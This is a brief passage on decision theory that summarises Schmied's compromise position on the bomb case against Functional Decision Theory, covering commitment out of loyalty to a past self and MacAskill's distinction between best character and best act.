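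Schmied proposes a compromise that accepts the critics' judgment that taking the bomb is irrational. Under it, you commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand, and you take the bomb out of loyalty to your past self. Schmied says this leads to the same choices as FDT without any claim about changing the past. MacAskill could accept most of it, since he already distinguishes the best character from the best act.

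Schmied also says that whether anyone could keep such a commitment with their life at stake is an empirical question. If you would lose your nerve when you saw the bomb, you would pay despite your commitment, and the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen that.
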